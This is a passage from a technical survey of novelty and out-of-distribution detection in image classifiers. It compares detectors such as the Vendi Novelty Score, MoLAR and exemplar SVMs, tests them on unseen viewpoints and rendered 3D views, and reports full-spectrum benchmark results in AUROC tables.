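where ĥ is the input's feature vector scaled to length 1. An image that lies along the class's main direction adds little diversity, and one at right angles to it adds the most. The detector adds up these values for the most probable classes, giving more weight to likelier ones, and can then subtract a similar term for the whole training set. It has one summary per class where an exemplar bank has one classifier per example, and it trains on no negatives. Scoring an input takes about C·D multiplications.

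The main competing detectors included relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole. The first table gives AUROCs for ResNet-18 networks trained on the known dataset, each averaged over the novel datasets in its group.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
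| Maximum softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.3% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 91.2% | 94.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

With CIFAR-100 as the known dataset, nearest-neighbour search that stored all the training images did no better than maximum softmax on near-OOD images, but almost five points better on far-OOD images, which included digits and textures. Maximum softmax did worse on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones, so near-OOD inputs aren't always harder to detect.

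Changing the training loss made little difference to nearest-neighbour search in this setting. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) tested a loss designed to improve out-of-distribution detection, and the AUROC of nearest-neighbour search went from 80.2% to 80.1% on the near group and from 82.4% to 82.8% on the far group.

Pasarkar and Dieng also tested networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The near-OOD sets were SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets contained images of plants and animals from iNaturalist, images of textures, and varied photographs from OpenImage-O. One competing detector, SCALE, rescales a network's features before computing the logits. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50.

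| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 92.8% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 79.1% | 96.1% | 79.6% | 92.7% |

(The table omits nearest-neighbour search because the paper prints identical results for it on both networks, probably through a copying error.)

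SCALE had the best scores in the table on ResNet-50 and the worst on ViT-B/16. It assumes that known images produce stronger activations than novel ones, which isn't always true of transformers. Energy can also lose its advantage when the network changes. In *GHOST* (2025), both energy and the largest logit did worse than maximum softmax on seven of eight novel datasets with the large network ConvNeXtV2-H. But when Bisgin and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained only on known classes, the largest logit had a higher AUROC than maximum softmax for all three sets of unknown classes.

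Even the better detectors accepted many near-OOD images. On ViT-B/16, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the Vendi Novelty Score accepted 84% of SSB-Hard images and 45% of NINCO images. It accepted 17% of images from iNaturalist, one of the far-OOD sets.

On ResNet-50, classifying and scoring an image took 0.78 milliseconds with the Vendi Novelty Score and 64.66 milliseconds with relative Mahalanobis distance. The Vendi Novelty Score also worked about as well when the class summaries came from 1% of the training images, which suggests that a detector doesn't always need a large store of examples. But it still relied on a classifier that had learned from all the training images.

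### Exemplars and prototypes on pretrained features

A network pretrained on a large, varied dataset can supply features without further training. In *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, Mannix and Bondell (2023) built a detector called MoLAR on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. They kept DINOv2 fixed and trained a small network, called a projection head, on top of it.

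To choose the exemplars, MoLAR groups the training images into clusters by their DINOv2 features and takes the image nearest the centre of each cluster. It then classifies an input by its similarity to the exemplars:

probability of class y = Σ over exemplars of class y of exp(ẑ · ẑ_i / τ) / Σ over all exemplars of exp(ẑ · ẑ_i / τ)

Here ẑ and ẑ_i are the projection head's outputs for the input and for exemplar i, scaled to length 1. The parameter τ controls how quickly an exemplar's influence decreases with distance. Training adjusts the projection head to raise the probability of the correct class. The novelty score is 1 minus the input's cosine similarity to its nearest stored image, which can be an exemplar or any training image.

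MoLAR's exemplars share one projection head and are scored against each other in a single formula, so their scores need no separate calibration. An exemplar-SVM bank instead has a separate classifier for each exemplar. MoLAR's negatives are images of other known classes, with no background set.

Prototype methods also describe each class by one or more points in feature space, but the points needn't correspond to real images. CIDER learns one centre per class and PALM learns several. Mannix and Bondell trained both on the same fixed DINOv2 features and used nearest-neighbour distance as the novelty score for every method. The table gives AUROCs. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet, tested against the same novel datasets as before.

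| Method and stored images | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 alone, all images | 95.8% | 98.1% | 89.9% | 92.2% | 86.3% | 93.1% |
| CIDER, all images | 92.4% | 97.6% | 76.5% | 91.2% | 86.7% | 96.2% |
| PALM, all images | 94.3% | 98.6% | 86.4% | 95.7% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| MoLAR, all images | 95.4% | 99.1% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 90.7% | 96.7% |
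| DINOv2 alone, exemplars | 93.9% | 94.7% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| MoLAR, exemplars | 94.4% | 98.0% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The exemplar versions used only 40 images for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100 and 600 for ImageNet-200. With exemplars, MoLAR lost about one point on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on the other two datasets, where its near-OOD results improved slightly. On ImageNet-200, the extra time needed to check each image for novelty fell from 0.75 to 0.002 milliseconds.

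These results are encouraging for small banks, but the choice of exemplars mattered. On CIFAR-10, using cluster centres instead of randomly chosen exemplars raised MoLAR's near-OOD AUROC from 89.6% to 94.4%. A version that used labels only for the few exemplars, and treated the other training images as unlabelled, reached 93.1% on the same test and 95.2% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100.

Further training on the known classes didn't always improve DINOv2's original features. CIDER lowered DINOv2's near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 by more than 13 points, while MoLAR raised it by five. On CIFAR-10, no trained method matched DINOv2's own near-OOD result when all images were available.

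DINOv2, which supplied the features, was pretrained on a collection that included some of the benchmark datasets, so some of the images treated as novel were not new to it. Mannix and Bondell also expect MoLAR to do poorly on images very different from those in that collection.

### How the features change the ranking

Ordinary classification training can work as well for exemplar methods as training a network specifically to group similar images. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks with four objectives on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

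Cross-entropy, the standard objective for classifiers, rewards a high probability for the correct class. Prototype loss pulls images towards the mean of their class, and triplet loss pulls images of the same class together while pushing other classes away. Average precision loss rewards a network for ranking members of a class above everything else.

Cross-entropy gave the most consistent AUROC overall on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, though other objectives were competitive in some settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features, because the novelty score also changed with the objective. The triplet networks used distance to the nearest training image, as a memory bank would, while the others used softmax probabilities. The results still show that exemplar-like training and scoring don't reliably beat an ordinary classifier.

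Networks trained in the ordinary way can be very poor at detecting novel inputs when all the known images are of one kind. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studied eight such datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples and rocks. A network that classifies tissue samples isn't trained to distinguish tissue from anything else, so training does little to preserve features that would do so. Some of the networks had an FPR95 above 50% even on images from completely different domains.

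DINOv2 had the opposite weakness, with an FPR95 of 1.09% for images from other domains but 81.21% for unknown classes from the same domain. The second figure is not far from the 95% expected from random guessing. DINOv2 did well at near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, however, where the classes are everyday objects and animals.

The study's remedy was to train each network both to classify the known images and to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the known classes. With ResNet-50, this lowered FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for virtual-logit matching and 12.9 for nearest-neighbour distance. The detectors' formulas didn't change, so the gains came from better features. An exemplar-SVM bank would probably gain too, since it also depends on the features to separate known inputs from novel ones, but the study didn't include one.

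### What a background set adds

Because DINOv2 features alone gave strong results, exemplar detectors may no longer need a background set. No experiment has tested this directly, but Bisgin and colleagues measured the effect of negative images on a whole network. They trained some networks to give every known class an equal probability when shown a negative image. The negatives in the dog-breed test were other four-legged animals, and in the mixed test they came from groups similar to the known classes.

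The table gives AUROCs without and with this training. The first pair of figures is for new images of the negative classes, and the second is for images of classes the network had never seen.

| Test and detector | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs, maximum softmax | 78.1% → 99.3% | 88.1% → 96.6% |
| Dogs, largest logit | 86.0% → 99.6% | 96.9% → 97.9% |
| Dogs, Extreme Value Machine | 87.7% → 91.8% | 91.6% → 91.9% |
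| Mixed, maximum softmax | 73.6% → 91.2% | 80.1% → 83.4% |
| Mixed, largest logit | 72.0% → 91.5% | 83.6% → 83.4% |
| Mixed, Extreme Value Machine | 74.3% → 83.8% | 81.5% → 82.8% |

Negatives helped most when the test images came from the same classes as the negatives. For unknown classes, only maximum softmax in the dog-breed test improved by a large amount. In the hunting-dog test, results for unknown classes fell by about two points for the largest logit and almost three for the Extreme Value Machine.

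These negatives changed the network's features. Bisgin and colleagues suggest also using them as negatives for the Extreme Value Machine's individual models, but they didn't do this. That experiment would come closer to showing how a background set affects a bank of detectors.

Finding useful negatives is another problem. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) ranks artificial negatives as least informative, auxiliary negatives from other data as more informative, and true anomalies as most informative. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) used scene photographs as negatives for ImageNet and ImageNet photographs as negatives for scenes. They concluded that a suitable background class can help but is impractical to find for large image datasets. With 1,000 or more known classes, it is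 hard to collect images that contain none of them.

The training data can itself serve as the background. Relative Mahalanobis distance, for example, is roughly a whitened exemplar detector that uses the class mean as the exemplar and the whole training set as the background.

In Pasarkar and Dieng's tests of the Vendi Novelty Score, the benefit of subtracting a similar background term depended on the network. Subtracting it changed the average AUROC by less than 0.1 points on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but raised it from 86.7% to 88.8% on Swin-T, which is a transformer like ViT-B/16.

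A broad background set would probably add little to strong features when the novel inputs are very different from the known ones. Comparing DINOv2 features directly already gave AUROCs of 92% or more on the far-OOD tests when all the training images were available. Near-OOD detection has more room for improvement, especially where DINOv2 confuses classes from the same domain. For example, a background set of other tissue types might help a detector for one tissue sample ignore the features that all tissue shares, whereas random photographs would mostly teach it to recognise tissue.

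A direct test would compare cosine similarity, whitened distance and exemplar SVMs using the same features and exemplars. It would train the SVMs on both broad and closely related background sets, and the background classes would differ from those of the novel test images. Otherwise, the bank of SVMs could score well because it had been trained on examples of the classes it was supposed to reject.

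## Experiments on unseen viewpoints and object variation

A fixed bank of detectors can reject a new view of a known object, as the two-feature example showed. The closest measurements of how often this happens come from object detection, because a fixed bank would classify a known object as novel if none of its detectors found it. But the experimenters didn't label inputs as known or novel, and only some of them used exemplar detectors.

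### Which classes exemplar SVMs find

On PASCAL VOC 2007, the original exemplar SVMs had a mean score of 0.227, but their results varied greatly from class to class. Kobayashi lists them in full, and these are some of the highest and lowest:

| Class | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.480 |
| Horse | 0.447 |
| Car | 0.411 |
| Bus | 0.397 |
| Bottle | 0.131 |
| Chair | 0.116 |
| Dining table | 0.111 |
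| Bird | 0.077 |
| Cat | 0.052 |
| Dog | 0.031 |

Malisiewicz and colleagues observed that each of their train detectors responds to one type of train in one orientation. Detectors this specific can still cover a class if its members look similar and people usually photograph them from the same few directions. Bicycles and buses nearly meet these conditions. A cat can curl up, stretch or sit facing away, and each pose gives a rigid HOG template a different set of edges to match.

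Pose can't be the whole explanation, since horses bend too. The photographs may have made horses easier to find, because a ridden horse in full view has a fairly predictable shape. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) compared the horses in two editions of PASCAL VOC. In the 2007 edition, 57.5% of the horses had riders, compared with 29.1% in the 2010 edition, because the earlier one had many more pictures of sporting events. Only 15.8% of the 2007 horses extended past the edge of the picture, and 7.1% were partly hidden by other objects.

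Some rigid objects also scored badly. Chairs vary widely in design, dining tables are often partly hidden by chairs and plates, and bottles tend to be small in the picture. The class scores don't separate these causes. They also measure whole banks of detectors, in which one detector can find an object that another misses, and both false detections and missed objects can lower a score. The 0.031 for dogs therefore doesn't show how often a detector trained on one view of a dog would miss another view of the same dog.

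### Removing whole viewpoints from the training data

A more controlled test leaves certain viewpoints out of training but includes them in testing. Pepik, Stark and colleagues (2013) did this in *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors From Sparse Viewpoint Data*, using photographs of cars from eight directions. Their detector had one rigid HOG template for each direction, and they used a single training image for each direction they kept.

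An ordinary SVM learns nothing useful about a direction for which it has no images. Pepik and colleagues tried to fill the gap with knowledge from other detectors. They first trained five source models on cars, using 15 images of every view for each model, and recorded which weights tended to be large together. They then trained the new detector with the penalty

wᵀ(I − λΣ)w

in place of the usual ‖w‖². Here w contains the weights of all eight templates, I is the identity matrix, Σ records how the weights varied together in the source models, and λ controls how much this record matters.

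Suppose there are just two weights, a in the front template and b in the side template, and that they were always equal in the source models. If every entry of Σ is 1, Pepik and colleagues' rule gives λ = 0.45, and the penalty is

a² + b² − 0.45(a + b)²

If the front images fix a at 1 and there are no side images, the ordinary penalty a² + b² is smallest when b is 0. The new penalty is smallest when b is about 0.82, so the side template gets most of the weight it would have had in a source model.

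The method's average precision was 99.7% in the easiest test, with one of the eight views missing, and 88.1% with up to six missing. It fell to 30.7% when the detector was trained on a single image of a car seen from the front left. A detector that found every car in that view and none in the others would score roughly 12.5%, so this one probably also found some cars seen from other directions.

Pepik and colleagues report large gains over the plain SVM in these tests. A weaker version of their method, which linked only matching patches of the car's surface in neighbouring views, barely improved on the SVM, beating it by 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points in the two hardest tests. The full method also helped when every view was available but examples were scarce. With one image per view, it beat the plain SVM by at least 20.1 points on average across the object classes. With all the training images,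 the two were almost equal, at 83.5% and 83.1%.

These results are less encouraging for exemplar SVMs than they look, because the source models had learned from 15 images of each view that was missing from the detector's training data. An exemplar SVM uses the ordinary penalty, which carries no information about how one view relates to another.

Pepik and colleagues also tested cars in street scenes filmed from a moving vehicle, where some viewpoints were naturally rare; only 16 cars in the training data faced right. They trained one detector for all cars, a bank with a detector for each of seven body types, and a bank with a detector for each of 23 models, such as the Fiat Panda. For at least ten of the models, no more than one viewpoint appeared in both the training and the test images. The last two columns count a detection as correct only if the system also identified the car's viewpoint.

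| Detectors | Plain SVM | With transfer | Plain SVM, correct view | With transfer, correct view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all cars | 86.6% | 90.7% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| One per body type | 88.7% | 90.1% | 58.1% | 66.1% |
| One per model | 83.3% | 89.4% | 40.3% | 65.2% |

Splitting cars by body type helped the plain SVM, but splitting them by model left too few examples for each detector. Even so, the 23 separate detectors found cars fairly well, probably because a detector for one model could respond to another model seen from the same angle. A novelty detector that only has to recognise cars would benefit from this overlap.

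The overlap can't help when the system must recognise a particular kind of car. When each body-type detector had to find its own type, the plain SVM averaged 41.2% and the transfer method 53.3%. For sedans, which appeared in the test from viewpoints absent from training, the plain SVM scored 48.7% and the transfer method 69.4%. Each of these detectors learned from several images, so a detector trained on a single example could do worse.

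### Rendering the missing views

Another way to cover unseen viewpoints is to render a 3D model of an object from those viewpoints and use each picture as an exemplar. In *Sliding Shapes for 3D Object Detection in Depth Images*, Song and Xiao rendered each 3D model from hundreds of viewpoints and trained one exemplar SVM for each rendering. Their images recorded the distance to each surface instead of its colour, so the detectors didn't have to handle different textures and lighting.

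Aubry and colleagues tested their chair detectors on ordinary photographs. They rendered 3D models of 1,393 chairs from 62 viewpoints each, which gave 86,366 pictures. Besides their part detectors, they tested a bank of whole-chair detectors, one for each picture, computed by the same formula. The bank's average precision was only 0.055 on 247 chairs, even though they had left out photographs that the dataset marked as difficult or in which the chair was partly hidden or cut off.

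Aubry and colleagues also asked people to judge the bank's most confident correct detections. The matched 3D model's pose was very similar to the photographed chair's in 52% of cases, but its style matched accurately in only 3%. The researchers concluded that chairs vary too much for whole-chair matching, even with more than a thousand designs. Their main system, which matched parts, also missed some chairs of types absent from the collection, such as sofa-like ones. A fixed bank could label such a chair as novel even if it had stored other chairs from every angle.

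A later study suggests that the number of designs was not the only problem. In *Deep Exemplar 2D-3D Detection by Adapting from Real to Rendered Views*, Massa, Russell and Aubry (2015) used the same pictures but described them with neural network features. Their method was a memory bank rather than a set of exemplar detectors. It compared each window of a photograph with every stored picture by cosine similarity and calibrated the scores on random image patches.

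With plain white backgrounds behind the rendered chairs, average precision was 17.9%. The system favoured dark chairs on pale backgrounds, which looked most like the renderings. Adding photographic backgrounds to the stored pictures raised the score to 36.4%. Massa and colleagues did better by training a small extra layer to convert a photograph's features into those of a rendering:

φ(x) = max(0, Ax + b)

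Here x contains the photograph's features, and training chooses A and b. Each training pair showed the same 3D model in the same pose, once on a white background and once on a photographic background. With this layer, the score on chairs reached 52.3%. The stored views were the same as in the 17.9% test, so much of the earlier failure came from differences between renderings and photographs rather than from missing viewpoints. Calibration mattered even more, since the same system scored 5.6% without it.

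An object's contents can affect detection in a similar way to its pose. Massa and colleagues also tried to find particular pieces of IKEA furniture, using 756 rendered views of each. The score was 35.4% for the Poäng armchair but only 6.2% for one version of the Billy bookcase and below 1% for two others. Almost all the missed bookcases were cluttered, for example with books of different colours, while the most confident false detections included many parts of empty bookcases. A bank like this might treat a bookcase in a home as novel once its owner had filled it.

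### More views or more shapes

Massa and colleagues also varied which of the 86,366 chair pictures they stored. In some tests they chose individual pictures at random, and in others they chose whole chairs at random and kept all 62 views of each.

| Stored pictures | Number | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All views of 5 chairs | 310 | 21.7% |
| Random pictures | 200 | 33.3% |
| All views of 40 chairs | 2,480 | 33.9% |
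| Random pictures | 500 | 37.6% |
| All views of 160 chairs | 9,920 | 44.6% |
| All views of all 1,393 chairs | 86,366 | 50.0% |

(This comparison used a slightly simpler version of the extra layer, so the top score is 50.0% instead of 52.3%.)

The 200 random pictures would come from about 186 different chairs on average, usually with one view of each. They did about as well as 2,480 pictures of 40 chairs. With a limited number of detectors, storing many designs from a few angles therefore worked better than storing a few designs from every angle.

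The result depends on the test photographs, though, which showed chairs of many designs, mostly from the angles at which people normally take pictures. A household robot may instead see the same six chairs every day, but from the floor, from above or when the chairs are lying on their side. It would probably gain more from extra views.

### How quickly the bank grows

The size of a bank that covers every combination of shape and viewpoint is

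N = S × A × E

where S is the number of shapes, A the number of azimuths (directions around the object) and E the number of elevations (angles above or below it). *IM2CAD* (2016) describes a system for matching furniture to 3D models that used 9,193 models, 16 azimuths and two elevations, or 294,176 pictures in all. Both elevations were above the horizontal, and Aubry and colleagues also rendered their chairs only from the upper half of the surrounding sphere. Neither collection would include the underside of a chair.

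The table gives the number of detectors needed to cover Aubry and colleagues' 1,393 chairs from every azimuth and from 60° below the horizontal to 60° above it, for different spacings between views. The last column uses the limit derived earlier, which guarantees that a bank of detectors accepts at most 5% of unknown inputs.

| Spacing | Azimuths | Elevations | Detectors | Unknown inputs each may accept |
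|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 12 | 5 | 83,580 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10° | 36 | 13 | 651,924 | 1 in 13 million |
| 5° | 72 | 25 | 2,507,400 | 1 in 50 million |

Halving the spacing from 10° to 5° almost quadruples the size of the bank, because it doubles the number of azimuths and nearly doubles the number of elevations. The limit is still stricter than necessary if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

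Training the 10° bank by Malisiewicz's method would take about 326,000 processor-hours, at half an hour per detector. The formula takes about one second per detector, so it would take 181 hours. Searching is also slow. In 2014, Aubry and colleagues needed two minutes on 80 processor cores to run their 800,000 part detectors on one image. A year later, Massa and colleagues used a graphics card and took about 52 seconds to compare an image with 80,000 stored views.

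Distance, lighting and the object's own movement also multiply the number of detectors needed. If a cat's head and each of its four legs can take three positions, the cat has 3⁵, or 243, poses. Covering every pose from all 468 viewpoints of the 10° grid would take 113,724 detectors for one cat, without counting the positions of its tail or the bend of its back.

### Sharing parts between exemplars

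Storing parts instead of whole poses avoids much of this growth. In the cat example, five parts with three positions each would need 15 part templates per viewpoint instead of 243 whole-cat templates. One template for a raised front leg could then be used for every pose with that leg raised.

Zhu and colleagues tested how much this helps by comparing three kinds of model, all based on linear templates and HOG features:

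- Separate rigid templates, each trained on a group of similar images.
- Templates built from shared parts, using only the arrangements of parts found in the training images.
- A deformable part-based model, which uses shared parts but can also put them into new arrangements.

They trained the face models on up to 900 pictures from 13 viewpoints, and tested them on faces in everyday photographs. In one version people had marked the parts of the face by hand, and in another the training program chose the parts itself. The bus models used only parts chosen by the program. These are the average precisions:

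| Model | Faces, marked parts | Faces, chosen parts | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 76% | 76% | 56% |
| Shared parts, known arrangements | 85% | 78.5% | 64% |
| Shared parts, new arrangements | 91% | 79% | 63% |

(The separate templates have no parts, so their result for faces is the same in both columns.)

Sharing parts helped in every test. Allowing new arrangements made a clear difference only with hand-marked parts, where it raised the score from 85% to 91%. With parts chosen by the program, using around 1,000 stored arrangements worked almost as well as allowing new ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that new arrangements matter most for rare shapes, which even a large training set may lack. They estimated that separate templates would need about 10 billion training faces to match the best part model.

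They conclude that exemplar methods need to share information and recombine parts to recognise configurations they haven't stored. However, their separate templates each learned from a group of images and worked best with around 100, unlike exemplar SVMs, which learn from one positive example. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how one detector per example would perform.

More direct evidence comes from Aubry and colleagues, who replaced each whole-chair detector with ten part detectors for the same view and let the parts shift slightly. Average precision rose from 0.055 to 0.339, and the share of accurate style matches rose from 3% to 21%. Because the parts still had to come from the same stored view, the gain came from tolerating partial matches and small changes in shape, not from combining parts of different chairs.

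A model that accepts new arrangements of chair legs, seats and backs may also accept a stool or a walking frame, so a novelty detector based on it could miss unfamiliar objects. Aubry and colleagues' system sometimes mistook the checkered pattern of a window for the back of a chair, and it found chair-like shapes in the background of other photographs. They didn't measure how often unfamiliar objects caused such errors.

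### What learned features changed

With learned features, exemplar SVMs improved greatly on the animals where they had performed worst. Kobayashi trained his version of the detectors on HOG features and then on features from a neural network. The last column gives results without pooling, a setup closer to a fixed bank that relies on its single highest score.

| Class | HOG | Neural network | Neural network, no pooling |
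|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.513 | 0.669 | 0.617 |
| Horse | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.561 |
| Chair | 0.127 | 0.285 | 0.180 |
| Bird | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.390 |
| Cat | 0.059 | 0.474 | 0.332 |
| Dog | 0.100 | 0.508 | 0.375 |
| Mean of 20 classes | 0.236 | 0.514 | 0.407 |

The score rose fivefold for dogs, eightfold for cats and about 30% for bicycles. Part of the improvement may come from a change in how the system searched each image. With HOG it tested windows at regular positions, but with the neural network it tested regions that another program picked out as likely objects. That change alone seems unlikely to explain why birds, cats and dogs gained so much more than bicycles.

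Each exemplar SVM still had one positive example, but its features came from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of animals in many poses. The detector therefore relied less on its single example than detectors in the HOG system did.

Pooling also raised the exemplar SVMs' mean from 0.407 to 0.514. A single linear SVM per class had a mean of 0.455, and the pooled exemplar SVMs beat it on 19 of the 20 classes. Chairs remained difficult in every version, which fits Aubry and colleagues' finding that differences in design, as well as viewpoint, are a problem.

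### Viewpoint and shape in neural networks

In *Learning Deep Object Detectors from 3D Models*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2014) tested viewpoint and shape separately using AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. They trained it on ImageNet, trained it further on PASCAL VOC, and then trained a classifier for each class on the network's features. Each classifier had many positive examples, so these were not exemplar detectors.

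For the viewpoint test, Peng and colleagues chose 12 classes that look very different from the front and from the side, such as horses. They removed one of the two views from the classifiers' training data but tested them on both. The mean score fell by less than two percentage points, although this also removed about half of the training examples. However, the network had already been trained on both views. When they also removed front views from the fine-tuning data, the score fell by five points, or about 8%, but the original ImageNet training had still included front views.

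The shape test used images rendered from 3D models, with between 5 and 25 models for most classes. Halving the number of models cut the mean score from 28.9% to 23.5%, a relative loss of about 19%. The comparison with viewpoint is rough because the tests used different kinds of images, but it agrees with Massa and colleagues' result that varying the chairs mattered more than varying the angles.

An exemplar detector might benefit less from these features than Peng and colleagues' classifiers did, because a single example can't show which features change with the viewing angle.

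### A new elevation and other types of car

A network that performs well on familiar angles may not perform well on a new one. In *Semantic Part Detection via Matching*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained models to find parts of sedans, such as headlights and licence plates. In one experiment, all the training photographs were taken from various directions around the car at its own level, and all the test photographs were taken from at least 10° higher.

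They tested two neural networks, Faster R-CNN and DeepVoting, and a matching method of their own. The matching method renders a 3D model of a car from the angle of the photograph and finds corresponding points in the two pictures. The table compares mean average precision on the new elevation with results from the main experiment, in which training and test photographs covered a similar range of angles.

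| Method and test | 16 training photographs | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, usual angles | 31.6% | 43.1% | 55.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, new elevation | 16.0% | 21.8% | 19.9% |
| DeepVoting, usual angles | 33.3% | 37.7% | 49.2% |
| DeepVoting, new elevation | 8.6% | 27.7% | 33.8% |
| Matching to a 3D model, usual angles | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.4% |
| Matching to a 3D model, new elevation | 45.3% | 47.0% | 45.9% |

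Increasing the number of training photographs from 16 to 64, all taken from the same height, raised Faster R-CNN's score by almost 24 points on the usual angles but only about four on the new elevation. DeepVoting, which also learns how parts are positioned relative to each other, gained more from the extra photographs. The matching method lost no accuracy at the new elevation because it could render the car from that height.

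The networks had small training sets, so current ones trained on huge image collections would probably do better. The experiments also tested models that find parts of a car, so they don't show how often an exemplar detector would reject a whole car seen from a new height. A bank of exemplar detectors does share a weakness with Faster R-CNN, since neither has a 3D model for working out how an object looks from another angle.

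A 3D model was less useful when the shape of the car changed. Bai and colleagues trained all three methods on sedans and tested them on other types of car:

| Method | Sedan | SUV | Minivan | Hatchback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.1% | 41.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepVoting | 37.7% | 37.2% | 30.7% | 31.6% |
| Matching to a 3D model | 47.3% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 32.0% |

The matching method's score did not drop at the new elevation, but it fell by about a third on hatchbacks. Its 3D model was a sedan, and rendering a sedan from more angles doesn't show what the back of a hatchback looks like.

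## Benchmarks that mix unfamiliar appearance with unfamiliar classes

The viewpoint experiments measured how well detectors find known objects that look different, but not whether they flag unknown objects. Most OOD benchmarks do include unknown objects, but their known test images look much like the training images, while their novel images often differ in style as well as class. A detector could therefore score well by flagging anything that looks unusual. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed a test in which a detector can't score well this way.

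### The full-spectrum test

A full-spectrum test includes known classes with a changed appearance, and the detector must accept them. One of the three benchmarks in the paper uses digits:

| Group | Test images | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Known, usual appearance | Handwritten digits from MNIST, the training source | Accept |
| Known, changed appearance | Photographed house numbers, and handwritten digits from another collection | Accept |
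| Near-OOD | Letters, clothing | Flag |
| Far-OOD | Textures, objects, scenes | Flag |

Without the changed digits, maximum softmax probability detected the letters with an AUROC of 88.8%. Adding the changed digits to the known images cut this to 32.5%, so a random letter was scored as more novel than a random known digit in only about a third of pairs. House numbers made up 57% of the known test images, so they had a large effect on the result.

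Yang, Zhou and Liu also tried a score that measures only style. It uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which reflect the general look of an image more than its content. Its AUROC on the ordinary test was 99.8% for letters and 99.9% for clothing, higher than any of the five detectors compared. A detector could therefore do almost perfectly on the ordinary test without recognising any digits. On the full-spectrum test, the style score averaged 70.3% for the same two sets.

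For another benchmark, they trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, then tested it on chest X-rays from two others. The near-OOD images were CT scans and X-rays of bones. Maximum softmax had an average AUROC of 21.7%, so it usually scored chest X-rays as more novel than the CT scans and bone X-rays.

### Full-spectrum results in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It added three sets of images to the 45,000 ordinary images of known classes. ImageNet-C has corruptions such as blur, noise and snow; ImageNet-R shows known objects in other styles, such as drawings; and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. The novel images stayed the same, so any change in AUROC came from the added known images.

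| Detector | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

GradNorm measures the size of the network's gradients. SHE compares an input's features with one stored template per class, so it is the closest of the three to a memory bank. Most of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested lost more than 10 points on near-OOD images. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups during training, lost the least: its score fell from 72.9% to 66.2%.

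Better training recovered some of the loss. AugMix, which blends each training image with altered copies of itself, raised SHE's near-OOD result from 61.2% to 69.7% but left its far-OOD result unchanged. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features also beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size in every comparison, including the full-spectrum ones.

### Novel images without a change of style

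These results show that altered images of known classes confuse detectors, but they do not show how well detectors recognise a new class in a familiar style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) measures this with novel images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet's 1,000 classes come, so the known and novel images were collected in the same way.

The main difficulty in building the dataset was making sure that the novel classes were novel. It excludes every known class along with its broader and narrower categories, because "frozen dessert", for example, includes the known class "ice cream". It also excludes all living things, because their categories overlap in ways that the ImageNet hierarchy doesn't record. As a result, it can't be used to test how a detector treats unfamiliar animals. Selecting classes that people can tell apart from the known ones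 by eye took 20 hours and ruled out pairs such as violin and viola. Checking for mislabelled images took six more hours. The final dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table reports average AUROCs. The novel images always come from ImageNet-OOD, and each column uses a different set of known images.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted images | Other styles (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
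|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
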